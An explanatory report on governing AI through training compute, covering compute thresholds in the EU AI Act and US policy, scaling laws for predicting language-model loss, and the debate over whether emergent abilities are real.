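# Compute as a forecastable and governable input to AI: scaling laws, thresholds and their limits

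## What it means to govern AI through compute

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the computing power it needs. Governments have tried asking who owns large clusters of AI chips, attaching legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and keeping certain buyers from getting the chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models above 10^26 operations. Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

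Compute is one of three technical inputs to an AI system, along with data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is the easiest of the three to govern, mostly because it is physical. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. A chip sits in one building, and while one customer uses it nobody else can use the same capacity. They give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. (Several of the report's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover.)

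Compute is easy to govern, but that is not enough. Regulators care whether a system could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, and judging that from the number of operations takes a good deal of reasoning.

### Operations, training and loss

"Compute" refers both to hardware and to the amount of calculation it performs. That amount is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a basic piece of arithmetic, such as an addition, on numbers that a computer stores as digits plus an exponent. The US order also counted integer operations, while the AI Act counts only FLOP.

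FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip can work. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A thousand A100s would therefore perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, and ten thousand would perform about 10^26. Real training runs reach only part of the peak speed, so they need more chips or more time.

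Rules use both units. The revoked US order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models.

Developers use compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, a computer runs data through a model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In inference, the finished model answers a request. A single inference uses far less compute than training. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 3 × 10^11 for one inference, a trillionth as much. But a popular service runs a great many inferences, and Sastry and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

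Training has two parts. Pre-training is the long main run, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then shapes the result, for instance by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, though they also cited estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They would count only pre-training compute, because existing scaling laws describe pre-training and because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The AI Act also counts compute used for anything else meant to enhance the model before release, including generating synthetic data. The two counts barely differ when post-training takes 1%, but the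 choice between them matters more as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

Developers pre-train a model to lower its loss, a score that measures how far off its predictions are. Researchers usually check the loss on text that was not in the model's training data. When they train a series of models with more and more compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, and each further improvement takes much more compute than the last. They can extend the curve to estimate the loss of a larger model before anyone trains it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, and Pistillo and colleagues note that the curve from smaller models predicted its final loss very accurately.

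### The chain of reasoning

The case for governing AI through compute rests on four claims: the operations that chips perform can be counted, the count predicts a model's loss, loss tracks capability, and capability tracks risk. Capability here means what the model can do for a user, such as writing working code, passing an exam or planning an experiment.

Heim and Koessler set out the last three steps and conclude that, because none of the correlations is perfect, training compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk". The overall correlation between compute and risk can be much weaker than the correlation at any single step. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three steps is a straight-line relationship with a correlation of 0.8 and that the errors are independent. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute accounts for only about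 a quarter of the variation in risk.

Why would a regulator use it anyway? Because a good correlation is only one of the things a rule needs.

A regulator needs a measure that is available early. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, using the model's design and the planned amount of data, and has to do so anyway because a leading run ties up tens of thousands of chips. No one can test a model's capabilities until it exists, or count its users until it is released.

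An outsider must also be able to check the figure. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long, without looking at the customer's code or data.

Then there is control, which has two sides. Someone must be able to withhold the thing, as a chip supplier can. And the developer must not be able to lower the number without giving something up. Heim and Koessler point out that a company could depress its score on some benchmark to escape a rule and keep nearly all of the model's ability, whereas with a fixed training method less compute means a weaker model. (The words "with a fixed training method" carry a lot of weight here, because methods improve.)

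Compute meets these requirements well but does badly on the remaining one, that the quantity correlate with what the rule is about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly finds that compute can be measured decently, estimated early and verified by outsiders, but that it predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how people distribute and adopt a model. The report advises against using compute alone. Heim and Koessler agree that direct estimates of risk and tests of capability are better proxies. But these are much harder to obtain, and they mostly don't exist yet when a regulator has to decide whom to look at.

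Compute is also a convenient measure for regulators because it rises with the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming a rather optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. A high enough threshold therefore leaves out most universities and small firms, so regulators don't have to write an exemption for them.

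### Two kinds of forecast

People who call compute "forecastable" can mean either of two things, and the evidence for them is different.

One forecast is of how much compute developers will use, which depends on budgets, chip supply and electricity. Pistillo and colleagues cite growth of 4 to 5 times a year in the training compute of notable models between 2010 and May 2024. At fourfold growth, the compute used to train the largest models rises tenfold in about twenty months, so a fixed legal threshold set at that level soon falls below it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is one person's round number,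 given while arguing against a 10^25 cutoff, but it is close to what the trend would predict.

Forecasts of when the growth must stop have a worse record. Pistillo and colleagues describe a 2018 analysis which found that the trend could last at most until sometime between 2022 and 2028. A 2022 repeat with more data moved that range to between 2030 and 2040.

The other kind of forecast predicts what a given amount of compute will produce. Scaling laws predict loss well, but regulators are concerned with what a model can do. They can't tell from a predicted loss whether a model will be able to find a flaw in banking software, and abilities of that sort have sometimes appeared quite suddenly as models grew.

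Either forecast can be wrong while the other is right. An official might know to within a few percent what a company will spend on its next training run but have little idea what the run will produce, or might have an excellent scaling curve but badly misjudge next year's budgets. A fixed compute threshold in a statute relies on both forecasts, because how many developers exceed it in three years depends on growth in compute, and whether exceeding it matters depends on what that compute produces.

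### Signal, filter and lever

Compute has three different jobs in policy, and they ask different things of the chain.

The least demanding use of compute is as a signal, with companies reporting what they have or what they are doing. Sastry and colleagues observe that before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did. The order asked for notice of large training runs and large clusters. Such reporting depends mainly on the first link, counting compute. Even if 10^26 operations implied nothing definite about danger, a government would still learn who is working at that scale and could ask them questions.

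Some proposals now go beyond single training runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company record all its compute use in a database, measured in chip-hours, so that outsiders can verify an agreed slowdown. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute. They say their baseline method would not be reliable if companies had a strong reason to cheat, but that further auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

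Heim and Koessler defend using compute as a filter to separate models that deserve a closer look from the great majority that don't. Under the AI Act, developers whose models cross the compute threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risks. Heim and Koessler compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which places special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although nobody thinks a platform becomes harmful at exactly that number. A filter that leads only to further scrutiny needs to be right only on average. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to run some unnecessary evaluations. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more worrying, and such models are possible. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, mentions AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein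 structures at a superhuman level after fewer than 10^23 operations of training. AlphaFold 2 is not a threat, but it shows how much a specialised model can do with a hundredth of GPT-4's compute.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing compute limits as the trigger for a pause in development. It acknowledges that compute is an indirect proxy but argues that capability tests can't find dangers nobody thought to test for. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to justify a few initial precautions, which regulators should be able to lift later, and would base all other measures on evaluation results. The disagreement is about how far to trust those evaluations.

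The third way to govern AI through compute is to change who gets it. Export controls are the main example, and they change with politics. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) reports that the Trump administration approved sales of certain advanced chips to customers in mainland China in December 2025, and that a House committee then backed bills to write chip controls into statute and require location tracking. Access can also serve as a reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests supplying the newest chips only to those who take part in a regulatory scheme. Public programmes that give academics computing time widen access instead of restricting it.

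Using compute as a lever works only if nobody can build a dangerous system without a lot of it, though not every large training run has to be dangerous. It fails when somebody finds another route, such as a better algorithm, smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A lever also does the most damage when the reasoning behind it is wrong, because it stops harmless work along with the rest and gives whoever allocates the chips a great deal of power.

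### Which links to trust

Counting operations is the most reliable step. The open questions there are mostly about definitions, such as whether to include the operations used to generate synthetic data. Loss can be predicted from operations almost as reliably, as long as the training method and the kind of data stay the same. Capability is harder to predict from loss, and capability has never been a close guide to risk, because risk also depends on who uses a model and how well others can defend themselves.

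Training compute is likely to become a weaker guide to a model's capability over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so the same 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute for each answer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) says the AI Act's threshold does not address this inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, but calls this measure imperfect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's stronger judgement that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

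Heim and colleagues argue that cheaper training lets more people reach any given level of capability, but that the most capable models will probably still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as more compute continues to improve capability. If they are right, regulators will be able to use compute to identify the most capable models for some time after any fixed threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, has stopped corresponding to a particular level of danger.

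## How training compute predicts a model's loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a loss of 1.9 means that the geometric average of p is about 15%.

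Nobody can calculate a large model's loss from first principles, so forecasts of it rely on scaling laws.

### The first power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, mostly worked with Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Theirs had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss depended strongly on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, and very little on the network's shape. For compute, spent as well as possible, they found

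L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. This is a power law, which means that multiplying compute by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left. With logarithms on both axes the curve becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend.

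The line must eventually bend, because it heads toward zero loss and text is never perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues also found a contradiction that would arise sooner. Under their recommended way of allocating compute, the amount of data grows slowly, and at some point the compute law predicts a lower loss than their separate law for data allows. They put that point at roughly 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down at or before it. They therefore did not expect the compute law to hold, in that form, up to the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

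Later formulas add a minimum loss, L∞, that would remain however much compute a developer used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual version, L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α. Only the reducible loss, the part above L∞, follows a straight line on logarithmic axes.

### Splitting compute between size and data

A developer can spend the same compute on a large model that sees little text or a small model that sees a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked which split gives the lowest loss. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with

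L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

E is the floor. An ideal predictor would still have this loss, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model: even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can't capture every pattern in the text. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the model has seen only D tokens and made a limited number of adjustments. The constants A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. (The α here is a different number from the one in the compute-only formula.)

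Kaplan and colleagues approximate training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Training then passes back through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more, for a total of 6 per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11, or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, in line with the published estimate of 3 × 10^23.

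The approximation leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of text the model reads at once. For six models, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a fuller count was between 1% lower and 10% higher than the approximation.

For a fixed C, choosing N also fixes D, at C/(6N). Putting this into the loss formula leaves only one unknown:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

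A larger model shrinks the size penalty and raises the data penalty. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which is where

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data would. Solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half. A developer with ten times the compute should then make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text.

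Hoffmann and colleagues tested this at large scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large text collection used for testing, although Hoffmann and colleagues warned that more training data is also more likely to overlap with the test text. They had only these two comparable runs at that scale. "Chinchilla" has since become the usual name for the formula and for the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

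### A worked example

DeepMind's published constants for the formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and refitted the formula. The DeepMind team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. DeepMind's paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

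The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla and that its other two methods of analysis supported. The new fit implies about 20:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

At 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N and C is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². So N is the square root of C/120. For 10^25 FLOP this gives about 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. The size penalty is then 0.050 and the data penalty 0.045, which makes the reducible loss 0.095 and the total 1.912. The same calculation for three amounts of compute gives:

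| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Reducible loss removed by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 | |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 | 34% |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 | 34% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 49 times the compute. Two successive tenfold increases lower the total loss by only 2.4% and then 1.7%, because most of it is irreducible. They raise the average probability the model assigns to the correct token from 14.1% to 14.8% and then to 15.3%. With no reducible loss left, that probability would be 16.2%.

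These numbers are a better guide to the shape of the curve than to its height. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for the floor alone, about as large as the whole improvement in loss from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. DeepMind's unrounded constants give a loss of 1.84 at 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.91, so two fits to largely the same experiments differ by more than the improvement from that tenfold increase in compute. The example also extrapolates far beyond the data. Even training a 16-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a two-thousandth of 10^26.

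Near the optimum, the exact split of compute between parameters and training tokens has little effect on loss. At 10^25 FLOP, the refitted formula puts the optimum at about 17 tokens per parameter, and using 20 instead raises the loss by less than 0.0001. Large departures from the optimum raise the loss more. For Gopher, the formula attributes 0.050 of the loss to limited model size and 0.132 to limited data, so the model was far too big for the amount of text it was trained on. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.081 and 0.075. The formula also implies that a run at 20 tokens per parameter would have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

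### Forecasting a run before paying for it

Developers use the law because they can usually afford only one attempt at a very large model. They first fix the architecture, the mix of data, the method for adjusting parameters and the rules for changing settings as models grow. Then they train small models of various sizes at each of several compute budgets. At each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point marks the best size. Developers extend a curve through these lowest points to predict the loss at a much larger budget and the number of parameters and tokens to use. If the forecast justifies the cost, they start the large run.

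A sensible developer also leaves the largest of the small runs out of the fit and checks whether the curve predicts them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends this check and repeating runs from different random starting points. It also explains that uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast reaches. Uncertainty about the loss floor adds to this, because the floor is hard to locate from small models, whose losses are all far above it.

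The best-known test is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to models that used the same method and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run started, without using any of its partial results. It measured loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and the final loss landed on the curve. (OpenAI also predicted scores on some programming problems, which is a harder kind of forecast.)

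This is good evidence that a developer can forecast loss over a very long range, but outsiders can't check much of it. OpenAI gave no figure for the forecast's error or for GPT-4's compute, and its chart shows compute only relative to GPT-4's. Readers also can't tell how many other forecasts the company made, so they can't rule out that it published only the most accurate one.

The Marin Community, an open AI research project, has since run a test that is much easier to inspect, and has released the models and the data behind its charts. According to its *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one model in the 2026 Delphi series, the team registered its forecast in advance for a run of 10^23 FLOP. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The forecast, based on runs about 300 times smaller, came within 0.2% of the final loss.

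*Meta Models* (2026) reanalyses the Delphi runs, with more mixed results. It uses 81 runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP to predict the loss of seven larger ones, at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The Delphi team's forecast has an average error of 0.018 nats, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the same 81 runs has an average error of 0.149. So even with a fixed recipe and the same data, the choice of formula and fitting method changed the average error eightfold. The lowest average error, 0.009, came from a Chinchilla fit with a machine-learning model correcting its errors, though at 10^23 FLOP that method was off by 0.032.

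Percentage errors make these forecasts look more accurate than they are, because the floor makes up most of the loss. On the curve in the worked example, total loss at 10^25 FLOP is 1.912, so an error of 0.2% is about 0.004 nats. That is 4% of the reducible loss, or as much as a developer would gain from about 25% more compute. An error of 1% corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in compute, so a forecast can be within 1% and still be fairly uninformative about where the model is on the curve. Delphi measures loss on different text, so these conversions don't carry over exactly, but its percentage errors call for the same caution.

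Newer formulas may help, especially when developers have only a limited set of small runs to work from. *Skaling* (2026) combines parts of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas and compares the result with Chinchilla on existing collections of training runs. On one collection, the two formulas predict the runs furthest from the fitted data about equally well when they are fitted to the full grid of smaller runs. When they are fitted to only an L-shaped part of that grid, the Chinchilla formula's error is about six times larger.

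The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies it to models of particle-physics data. The paper uses runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP to predict the loss of five models trained with up to 113 times as much compute, and all five forecasts were within 1%.

The public evidence is still limited to training runs well below the scale regulators care about. Delphi's largest run used a hundredth of the compute in the AI Act's threshold, and a thousandth of the 10^26 operations in the revoked US order. GPT-4 used more compute, but the evidence for it comes from OpenAI, which trained it.

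### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Both teams found smooth power laws but gave developers very different advice about model size. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with training compute, C, as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly C^0.5. For ten times the compute, that means a model 5.4 times larger or one 3.2 times larger. The difference grows with scale, and for a thousand times the compute the model would be 155 times larger or 32 times larger.

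The mistake was expensive, because developers acted on the earlier result. It influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, as Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, point out. They set out to find what had gone wrong by first reproducing the Kaplan result and then changing one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. They started from the Kaplan team's unadjusted exponent of 0.88, which the 0.73 corrects for batch size. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size moved like this:

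| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproducing Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Leaving it out of the compute count missed about 10% of the compute for large models, but around 90% for the smallest. Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, gradually rises. The Kaplan set-up gave every model the same long warmup, so some small models needed extra data to get through it when they should already have finished training. The settings in the last row include the batch size, which is how many tokens the model processes before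 each adjustment. Every model used the same large batch size, so small models made only a few hundred adjustments.

All of these problems were worst for small models, so they changed the slope of the fitted line instead of only shifting it up or down, and the error grows as the line is extended. The Kaplan fits still looked excellent. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the power law with the wrong exponent explained 99.9% of the variation in best model size (on a logarithmic scale), so a close fit to small runs can't show that the slope is right for large ones.

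Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the difference between their result and the earlier one to the learning-rate schedule. Porian and colleagues found that the schedule hardly affected the best split of compute between model size and data, and they reached the same 0.50 exponent without learning-rate decay. The Chinchilla exponent was therefore right, but the explanation for the earlier result was mostly wrong.

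*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It assumes the Chinchilla formula is true, simulates 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and counts their parameters as the Kaplan team did, excluding the embedding parameters that turn tokens into numbers. A power law fitted to these simulated models has an exponent close to 0.73. This explanation puts more weight on the team's parameter counting and small models than on its training settings. Under either explanation, a curve that looks straight over the measured range can have a different slope beyond it.

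The Chinchilla result may have a milder form of the same problem. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their line relating compute to the best model size bends slightly, so fits to small models and fits to larger ones give different predictions. They said they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large compute budgets.

### When the law applies

A scaling law applies to one training recipe. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* notes that the models in a fit typically have to belong to one family, with the same architecture and the same distribution of training data, and differ only in size and in the amount of training. Changing the optimiser or the data can shift the curve. The Chinchilla formula also assumes that the model never repeats training text, because it was fitted to runs that used less than one pass through the available data. It describes pre-training,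 so reinforcement learning needs its own curves.

The constants also depend on how researchers measure loss. Kaplan and colleagues point out that theirs change with how the text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. A company that reports a loss of 2.1 may well have a better model than one that reports 1.9, unless both used the same tokens and the same test text. Comparisons within one set-up are much safer. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on other kinds of text, the loss was higher than on the training text by a roughly constant amount, and the two improved in parallel.

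A loss forecast from compute alone also assumes that the developer divides the compute between parameters and training tokens in the way that minimizes loss. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule of thumb suggests, because a smaller model costs less to run. At 10^25 FLOP, a model trained on 200 tokens per parameter has 91 billion parameters, compared with 289 billion at the usual 20. The refitted formula gives the smaller model a loss of 1.921 and the larger one 1.912. A run at the usual ratio would reach a loss of 1.921 with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a legal threshold of 10^25 would treat two runs differently although the formula gives them the same loss. The error from ignoring this split is modest next to the other uncertainties, but it means that total FLOP isn't quite enough to predict loss without N and D.

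A scaling law fitted only to runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters predicts loss poorly at other ratios. If D is always 20N, the size penalty and the data penalty shrink together, so the fit can't separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that Chinchilla formulas fitted to fixed-ratio runs explained on average 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, and Kaplan formulas only 50%. Developers who plan to train a small model for a long time therefore need pilot runs with similarly high ratios of tokens to parameters.

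Researchers have not agreed on why these scaling laws hold. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them. Theory for much simpler networks suggests exponents of about one half for both penalties, while Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.34 and 0.28. A more recent proposal, *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025), observes that a model's loss falls quickly early in training, and then the fall slows abruptly. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it. This proposal, one of several, splits the scaling law into parts that researchers can study separately, but they then need to explain the slowdown itself.

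The regularity can be real without a theory to explain it. Kaplan and colleagues compare their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking its molecules. Engineers can use such a relationship long before anyone derives it, but they can't say in advance where it will stop holding. For scaling laws, the only way to find out has been to train a larger model.

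This makes the law less useful to a regulator than to a developer. A company with its own pilot runs can forecast the loss of its next model quite accurately. An official who knows only that the model will take 10^26 FLOP has no constants to put into the formula, and can't borrow another company's. The official can infer that the loss will be lower than if the same company had used 10^25 FLOP with the same recipe. To get a number, the official would have to ask the company for its forecast, and for the results of enough pilot runs to check it.

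## From loss to capability and risk

Governments and economists want forecasts of capability because pre-training loss is hard to translate into effects on jobs or public safety, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). One difficulty is that a capability can stay near zero for a long time while loss falls smoothly, and then rise quickly.

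### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a task has k steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the result, the model completes the task with probability p^k. The table shows a hypothetical series of models, each with ten times the compute of the previous one and half the error rate per step.

| Compute, relative to the first model | One step right | 10-step task | 50-step task |
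|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 80% | 10.7% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 77.6% | 28.2% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

A test of only the 50-step task would show almost no successes from the first three models, then a rise to better than even odds. The third model would score zero on a set of 100 such tasks about 60% of the time. Yet the error rate per step halved from each model to the next, including across the first three.

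Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, derive this effect from the scaling laws. If each step is one token of the correct answer, the definition of loss gives

p^k = e^(−k × loss)

where the loss is the average over those tokens. On a 50-token answer, the loss counts fifty times over. Small errors in a forecast grow in the same way: a model that gets 96% of steps right instead of 95% completes the 50-step task 13% of the time instead of 7.7%.

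Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the steps aren't really independent. In real tasks, some steps are also much harder than others, and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake. If the model can't do one essential step at all, its score stays at zero however much it improves at the others. The formula shows that smooth progress can produce an apparent jump, but not that every jump happens this way.

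### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

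Their most instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it did better than chance. More compute turned out to be enough, even though the people who knew GPT-3 best had a plausible alternative explanation for its failure.

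The compute needed for each of these abilities can differ between models. LaMDA, another Google model, needed about 10^23 FLOP to do the arithmetic that GPT-3 managed with a fifth as much. Wei and colleagues say that better training data could give a smaller model the same ability. They don't claim that any ability requires a particular amount of compute, and a regulator would need such a figure to base a compute threshold on an ability.

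Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They looked at claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, and found that over 92% appeared under two scoring rules. Neither rule gives any credit for a near miss. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other requires the model to put the highest probability on the correct option.

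They then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens of each answer were wrong, and the jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored slightly above chance. They also produced the effect on purpose by applying similarly strict scoring to image models that nobody had credited with emergent abilities.

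The dispute entered policy debate almost immediately. More than a thousand technology leaders had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in large AI experiments, partly because of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) presented the new paper as a reason to drop that concern. It quoted Schaeffer on artificial general intelligence: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The experiments can't support a claim that broad, because they mainly explained jumps that researchers had already found.

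Changing the scoring doesn't remove every jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models on the MMLU and C-Eval exams using the probability of the correct answer and other continuous scores. Performance still began to climb only once pre-training loss had fallen below a certain level. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the scoring objection in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved while the usual scores stayed flat, but they noted that this improvement couldn't be used to predict when the scores would start to rise.

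Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also found, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), that the usual ways of scoring multiple-choice tests weaken the relationship between performance and training compute. They first measured the log-probability each model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed options, the correlation was that high for just 40% of the questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

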